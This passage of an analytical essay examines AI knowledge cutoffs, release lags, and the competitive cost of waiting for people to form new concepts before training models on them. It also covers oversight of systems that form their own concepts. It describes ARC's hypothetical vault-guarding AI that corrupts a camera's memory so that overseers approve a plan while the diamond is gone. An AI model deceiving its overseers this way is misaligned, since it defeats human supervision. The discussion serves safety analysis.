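A government can also interrupt a model's use after release. Willison (2026) reproduces a notice of 30 June in which Anthropic said that the US Department of Commerce had lifted export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day. Customers who had lost access to Fable 5 could use Opus 4.8 without losing any recent knowledge, because both models had a cutoff of January 2026.

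OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in 2026. If a developer pauses before it has settled the pretraining text for its next model, it can keep collecting text during the pause. The model then comes out later but also has a later cutoff, so R grows and L does not. If the developer pauses during post-training, the pretraining text is already fixed, so each week of the pause makes the model a week more out of date at release.

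Suppose L is 4 months and R is 3, and a developer pauses post-training for a month. The old model's knowledge is then 8 months old instead of 7 when the replacement arrives, and the replacement's knowledge is already 5 months old instead of 4. The developer could use the month to continue pretraining on newer text, but would then have to repeat much of the post-training and testing.

The published dates don't show how much time the actual pauses added. Astra came out four months after its cutoff, a slightly shorter gap than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Opus 5.5 came out only two months after Opus 5, but Astra and Opus 5.5 might both have come out sooner without a pause. In August, after incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models behaving in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", so it is reasonable to expect longer testing of later models.

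European rules seem to add little delay. The European Commission's *General FAQ* requires a developer to publish a summary of a model's training data by the day the model goes on the market in the EU, and Anthropic dated its summary for Opus 5 the same day the model went on the market. A developer that trains a model further on new data may have to update the summary, normally every six months, which would be a modest burden even with monthly retraining.

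### When users move

A developer can switch the users of its own chat application to a new model overnight. Businesses that have built a model into their products usually choose when to switch, because a new model may break prompts and checks that worked with the old one. If a customer always switches M months after a release, the average age of the knowledge they use becomes

$$L+M+\frac{R}{2}$$

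If the lag from cutoff to release (L) is 4 months and the time between releases (R) is 3 months, customers who switch to each new model at once use a model whose knowledge is 5.5 months old on average. For customers who wait six months to switch, the average is 11.5 months. That six-month wait is longer than the lag from cutoff to release, and no improvement in training would shorten it.

Some customers wait far longer for a model with newer knowledge. OpenAI's *Models* still listed GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in August 2026. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to other companies' software, and by November its knowledge was 37 months old. Anthropic scheduled Claude Opus 4 for retirement on 15 June 2026, about thirteen months after release, when its reliable knowledge would be 17 months old.

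Retiring old models sooner would lower the average age, but customers need time to test a replacement. OpenAI commits to at least six months' notice for generally available models, according to *OpenAI models*, a page that tracks such commitments. At the pace of 2026, two models with later cutoffs could come out in that time.

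## Whether waiting for new human concepts is too slow to compete

A model trained on what people have written is always somewhat behind on new ideas. In the 22-month example of the update cycle, people took 12 months to write enough about an idea for a model to learn it, and faster training would not have shortened that time. A developer who waits for people to write about new concepts could therefore fall behind a rival whose systems work them out themselves.

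### The argument in four premises

1. Valuable work will increasingly need concepts that are absent from a model's training data.
2. A cautious developer waits until people have formed these concepts and written about them, and only then trains a model on them.
3. A less cautious rival can let its systems form their own concepts and learn from them without waiting.
4. The rival gains a decisive lead, meaning one that the cautious developer can't close.

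If all four are true, a developer can't both wait for people and stay competitive.

The reason for waiting is that a system with its own concepts is hard to supervise. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, points out that people have had much the same brains for 100,000 years, but their inventions, such as contraception, video games and nuclear weapons, have created choices their ancestors never faced. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. An AI system that kept forming concepts might likewise discover options its developer had never considered, and rules written in older concepts might not cover them.

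Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but several works defend parts of it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the alignment research group ARC on how to get a model to report what it knows, makes the clearest statement about competitiveness. Its main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show after each possible action. Suppose the system learns something about transistors that no person understands, and finds a way to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. People would see a diamond on the screen and approve the plan, even if the diamond was gone.

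One remedy is to have AI assistants do science and explain the results until people understand everything the vault system does. ARC objects that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, makes any change to the weights that improves predictions, whereas scientists change their picture of the world only in ways they understand. In ARC's example, a future version of AlphaFold that only predicts the shapes of proteins could take far less computation to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. ARC counts a safety method as competitive only if it needs slightly more computation than training the unsafe system, so a method that requires explanations may not qualify.

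This argument gives the third premise only limited support, because it shows that waiting for human understanding could be uncompetitive but not that this is likely. ARC deliberately looks for the worst case and rejects any method that could plausibly fail. It also accepts that either process could be the more efficient way to gain a particular kind of knowledge.

The argument from commercial pressure is easier to defend. *Alignment is not all you need* warns that developers who slow down for safety risk losing their advantage to less careful competitors. But that is true of any precaution that slows developers down, and how much they would lose by waiting for new human concepts depends on how often work comes to need them.

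### How much work a missing concept would affect

A simple model makes the first premise more precise. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its main input. Suppose that any given kind of task comes to need a new concept at an average rate of r times a year, and that a model's knowledge of new concepts is A years old. A task is unaffected if it has come to need no new concept in that time. If these changes happen independently, the probability of this is e^(−rA), so

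$$\text{share of tasks affected}=1-e^{-rA}$$

| Rate r per year | A = 22 months | A = 17.5 months | A = 7.5 months | A = 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 25% | 12% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 52% | 27% | 8% |

The 17.5-month column uses the release pace of mid-2026, and the last column could describe a rival whose systems form their own concepts. At the lowest rate, the rival gains only 6 to 8 percentage points over a developer who waits 17.5 or 22 months, but the gain rises to about 45 to 50 points at the highest rate.

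An affected task isn't necessarily a failed one, since the user might explain the concept in the prompt or do part of the work. If a missing concept lowers the value of a task by a fraction d on average, the overall loss is

$$d\,(1-e^{-rA})$$

With d at 0.3, the 60% in the table becomes an 18% loss. The value of d depends on whether a model can learn a deep concept from its context window, which is still disputed. If the critics are right that good notes are enough, d could be small even for difficult subjects. The loss could also be larger than calculated if the affected tasks are the most valuable ones.

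A developer could estimate r by collecting tasks from its customers and running the staged test for conceptual gaps on them. Suppose a model whose knowledge is a year old lacks a concept needed for 30 of 400 tasks, while an updated model has it. The share affected is 7.5%, so r is −ln(0.925), or about 0.08 a year. At that rate, a 22-month delay would affect about 13% of tasks. The tasks should be ones that customers need done now, including those they have stopped giving to the assistant because it failed, or the estimate will be too low.

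### What AI-led research says about the rate

New concepts would probably appear faster if AI systems did much of the world's research, and the leading laboratories say their systems already do a lot of research. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised this work. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

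The companies made all these measurements themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. Other results are less impressive. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that engineering is easier for agents than producing research that experts accept.

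Even if the laboratories' figures are accurate, they measure how much research AI systems do, not how many new concepts that research needs. They might even be evidence for a low r, because a model that leads a quarter of a laboratory's research presumably has most of the concepts it needs, either from training or from documents in its context window. The figures support a high r only if AI-led projects produce concepts that later projects need.

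### The case for a low rate

Some researchers no longer think that models' difficulty with new concepts is a major obstacle to very capable AI. They argue that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly through society, so a model can get very far by using existing ones well. AI research may be a particularly good example. It draws on statistics, reinforcement learning and the engineering of fast programs, whose well-developed concepts appear throughout the training data, and many possible improvements need little new understanding.

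If that is right, the first premise is false for the work that might matter most to competition. A developer could automate much of its AI research with a model that lacked all concepts from the past two years. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* also treats deriving a new conceptual scheme as a distinct mental procedure, central to philosophy. On this view, someone could be very good at ordinary work within a field without being good at deriving new conceptual schemes.

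Combining familiar ideas is also a large part of invention. Several groups often solve a long-standing problem at almost the same time, perhaps because it needed five ideas and somebody had just published the fifth. Models know far more published ideas than any one person, which should help them find such combinations. But this example also shows how much one missing idea can matter. If a model lacks each of five necessary ideas with a probability of 4%, the chance that it lacks at least one is

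$$1-0.96^5\approx18\%$$

assuming the gaps are independent. A low rate of new concepts could therefore still affect many of the hardest problems.

Reports from people who use models for original work are mixed. In March 2026, one experienced AI developer said models could be extremely clever and then suddenly fail to understand basic premises when he moved beyond familiar designs. They often proposed a design that looked similar to what he wanted but was wrong for the purpose. Another researcher thought such failures mostly come from missing context. He got much better results when he wrote long, detailed prompts that explained the problem, the dead ends he had tried and why they had failed. If missing context is the main cause, the model already had the necessary concepts, and these failures are weak evidence about r.

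### How long a cautious developer has to wait

The second premise doesn't set the length of the wait. In the example, the writing takes 12 months if the developer does nothing to speed it up, but the developer could pay the people who formed a concept to explain it immediately. They could write worked examples, exercises and accounts of common mistakes, and other experts could write their own explanations to add variety. If the writing took two months, with four months from cutoff to release and three months between releases, the average delay would fall from 17.5 months to 7.5. At an r of 0.5, the share of tasks affected would fall from 52% to 27%.

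This would work best for a concept that a few experts already understand well, and wouldn't help when people are still confused. Wei Dai (2019), in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, describes philosophical reasoning as a very slow but general way to handle distribution shift. People can notice that a moral question is unfamiliar and feel confused, instead of confidently applying what they already believe. They can then reason about it, but humanity has worked on some of these questions for thousands of years without a final answer.

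A developer can't wait for final answers to questions like these, so it has to decide how much agreement is enough, and that could differ by subject. A widely tested method for designing batteries is probably ready to use even if scientists still argue about why it works. A new idea of what counts as consent deserves more caution, because no experiment can show that the system has applied it correctly to new cases.

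### Whether models can form concepts without people

In one sense, AI systems already form concepts without people. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who had won. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect that people will need new words to understand how it plays. Human players developed terms such as "fork" and "pin" through years of playing and discussing games, but AlphaZero's training didn't require it to use these categories or to explain its own.

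The third premise is therefore plausible wherever a system can get plenty of data and software can check the results, but it is harder to defend for a general assistant. Byrnes argues that open-ended progress requires generating ideas, selecting the better ones, and accumulating them so that later work can build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper can do all three, and they come out knowing more mathematics.

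Selection can use outside evidence, such as an experiment, or internal judgement about whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. Byrnes calls this internal judgement discernment. He thinks it matters even in experimental science, because some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same number of measurements. Without discernment, a system needs huge amounts of trial and error, which is practical in chess but not when running a company.

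He wrote in early 2025 that no publicly available model combined the three to any significant degree. A model could detect that an idea was wrong, but doing so didn't change its weights. Methods for accumulation have improved since then. MIT News describes one in which a model trains on study sheets it writes from knowledge the user supplies, so this doesn't show a model forming a concept.

Some sceptics go further than Byrnes does in that essay and deny that a closed system of language models could ever invent useful concepts and get them into its own weights. The most direct challenge to this comes from mathematics. A model writes many attempted proofs in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step, so no person has to judge them. The developer discards the invalid proofs and trains the model on the rest, and the improved model then attempts harder theorems.

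The sceptics reply that Lean, a proof assistant, gives the model a perfect external check. People developed mathematics long before proof assistants existed, and nothing like Lean exists for law, economics or military strategy. Byrnes considers the objection that people have also made little progress in such fields because they lack clear tests. He thinks this is partly true but much too strong.

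### New proofs and new concepts

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts are strong evidence that models can find new proofs, but they don't show whether models can form new concepts.

Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not whether those definitions are useful. New definitions are also easy to produce. A short program could print "a space in which every set with property P also has property Q" for every ordered pair of two different properties from a list of 100, giving 9,900 definitions. Some would be new and a few might be useful, but the program would have no way to identify them. Curvature, by contrast, is useful because it lets mathematicians treat many different surfaces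 and spaces in the same way.

One possible test is whether a definition makes other work shorter. If a definition D takes ℓ(D) lines and appears in a collection of proofs, its value could be

$$V(D)=\sum_i\big(\ell_i^{\text{without}}-\ell_i^{\text{with}}\big)-\ell(D)$$

where each proof i has one length without the definition and another with it. A 40-line definition that saves 5 lines in each of 200 proofs has a value of 960, while one that saves 5 lines in only three proofs has a value of −25. This is only a rough guide, since a mere abbreviation can also save space and the value of an important concept may take years to appear.

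A model could apply this test without people, which makes the sceptics' position less secure in mathematics. A stronger experiment would have three steps:

1. One model proposes definitions and proves theorems with them, and software keeps the definitions that shorten many proofs.
2. The developer trains one copy of the model on these proofs, and another copy on proofs of the same theorems that avoid the new definitions.
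3. Both copies attempt new theorems from other parts of mathematics with the same amount of computation.

If the first copy did much better, the system would have formed useful concepts and learned from them on its own. It would also be good evidence if mathematicians used the definitions in their own papers, although that might take years.

Outside mathematics, a system could try out a new concept in simulations, compare the results with the real world and train on the concepts that led to good predictions. This might work for designing materials, where simulations are fairly accurate, but it would be much harder for politics or ethics. Wei Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing one's own hidden state, which affects how one later proposes and evaluates ideas. He thinks that machine learning might capture the evaluation, but that people's writing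 contains too few examples of new ideas and no direct record of the hidden state.

One suggestion in reply to Wei Dai is to build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and trust them once they agree with one another and with careful people. He objects that all the models might fail on a kind of problem nobody has thought of yet, so no one would know to test for it. The same objection applies to a rival that trusts its systems' new concepts because several copies of the same model approve of them.

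### How large the rival's lead would be

A rival with newer concepts has an advantage, but this doesn't make its lead decisive. Suppose two developers' systems improve at the same rate, 50% a year on some measure of useful work, and one is 20 months behind. The leader's systems are then

$$1.5^{20/12}\approx2.0$$

times as useful, and this ratio stays the same for as long as both keep improving at that rate. A twofold advantage could win most customers, but the other developer would still reach every level 20 months later.

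If the leader's concepts help it form more concepts, its rate of improvement may rise. Suppose two developers start with equally useful systems, and the leader's improve by 100% a year while the other's improve by 50%. After three years the leader's systems are 2.4 times as useful as the other's, and after ten they are about 18 times as useful. The fourth premise therefore requires that concepts speed up the leader's improvement in this way, and that other developers can't learn them soon afterwards.

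A rival may find it hard to keep new concepts secret. Customers will describe what the rival's products do, employees will move to other companies, and scientists will study the results. People can then write about the new concepts, and the cautious developer can train on that writing. A concept that exists only in the weights of the rival's model is harder to copy, especially if nobody at the rival can explain it.

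Learning from existing text may also take less computation than discovering something independently. A commenter on Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues that autonomous learning has no special advantage unless training data is scarce. The commenter guesses, but is very uncertain, that autonomous learning takes less than 100 times as much computation as supervised learning, and perhaps only about 5 times as much. Even a factor of 5 would save a follower considerable computation. But a developer at the frontier may well run out of useful text, and existing text can't teach a model concepts that nobody has formed yet.

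The rival's systems will also form some bad concepts. Byrnes warns that AI can produce a mass of nonsense when no person selects the good ideas. If each round of training builds on the previous one, an early mistake could affect many later ideas before anyone notices. The rival would then have to find the mistake and retrain. Customers might also prefer a product whose reasoning their own experts can follow.

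### Forming concepts together

A developer could also let models help people form concepts. People would choose the questions and decide which ideas to keep, while models searched the literature, suggested new categories and tried them on old data. Each accepted concept would come with an explanation, because at least one person would have helped form it.

The main cost is that people limit the speed. If a fraction h of the work needs human judgement and models do the rest s times faster, the overall speed-up is

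$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

If two thirds of the work needs people, even infinitely fast models can speed it up by a factor of only 1.5. The limit rises to 10 if only a tenth of the work needs people. Byrnes expects AI tools to make alignment researchers about 50% more productive. He thinks a tenfold increase would need systems that can select and accumulate ideas without people, the systems the cautious developer wanted to avoid.

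He also doubts that this arrangement will last. Current models need people to select ideas and build on them, so keeping people involved puts a developer at little disadvantage. Once systems can do this themselves, each human decision becomes a delay that a competitor can avoid by leaving people out. People may also understand less than their official role suggests. A scientist who approves 50 machine-written ideas a day will probably start to rely on the model's summaries.

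### Having models explain their concepts

A developer could instead let its systems form concepts freely but keep those concepts out of important decisions until people understand them. If it took three months to write, test and teach an explanation, about 12% of tasks would be affected at an r of 0.5, compared with 60% for a 22-month wait. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest giving such concepts new names, so that people and models can discuss them without a long description each time. They compare these names to the Dutch word "gezelligheid", a kind of cosiness and sociability that takes several English words to convey.

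The explanation has to be accurate as well as easy to understand. One way to check is to teach the concept to a group of experts and have them predict the system's decisions in new cases. If they do no better than experts who weren't taught it, they haven't learned the concept the system is using. A name alone doesn't guarantee that people will learn the concept. Hewitt and colleagues' later experiments produced machine-only synonyms, which had the right effect on models but made no sense to people.

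ARC considers a more ambitious method called imitative generalization. A program searches for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and people then adopt those changes. But the best new picture may not include familiar concepts such as "diamond". People could then predict what the camera will show without being able to tell whether the diamond was still there.

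ARC is still somewhat hopeful. It compares the problem to receiving the computer code of a simulated universe. Working out the code from scratch might take people tens of thousands of years, but if they were given it, they might connect it to everyday objects in a few years. The right connection might then seem obvious. A few years is a long time in competition between AI developers, and ARC doesn't expect people to have time to go through this whole process for every system. It hopes to use the idea to design a training method that finds the connection automatically.

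Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. But an impossibility result depends on its assumptions, so developers might still get honest explanations in many practical cases. Other researchers expect that systems about ten times as intelligent as people will still mostly use concepts people can understand. If so, explanations may take little effort to produce for the next few generations of models, and much more only later.

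Some decisions have to be made before they can be explained. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* points out that AI systems may have to extend human concepts in cases where people can't understand the decision. A developer could require the system to choose a familiar, reversible action in such cases. This would keep people in control but reduce performance somewhat, especially in fast-moving work such as defending computer networks.

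### Agreeing on a slower pace

Developers could remove the competitive pressure directly by agreeing, for example, not to train general assistants on concepts formed by their own systems until outside experts had reviewed them. In the simple model, this would lower r for everyone, because work would need new concepts less often. Halving r from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the share of tasks affected by a 22-month delay from 60% to 37%.

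*Alignment is not all you need* suggests that global coordination might help with the pressure to release systems quickly. Wei Dai mentions coordination as one way to protect human reasoning while people work out how to improve it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and that the industry coordinate the pace of progress.

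A limit on training models on machine-made concepts would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips from purchase records and find data centres by their power use, but they would need access to a company's training data and logs to detect this kind of training. It would also be hard to define what counts as a machine-made concept. A model that writes practice problems about a known theorem is probably not forming a concept, but one that invents a new classification to organise those problems might be. Evaluators embedded in the company could check such cases, although they might not understand the new classification.

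A slower pace also delays useful results, such as new medicines, and improves people's understanding only if they use the time to study what the systems have learned. Byrnes thinks the transition to systems that can accumulate their own ideas might take a couple of years, and that people will probably waste that time. An agreement could reduce that risk by requiring certain work before the limit is relaxed, such as showing that experts can predict a system's decisions from its explanations. If some leading developers stayed outside the agreement, those inside it would still face the original competitive problem.
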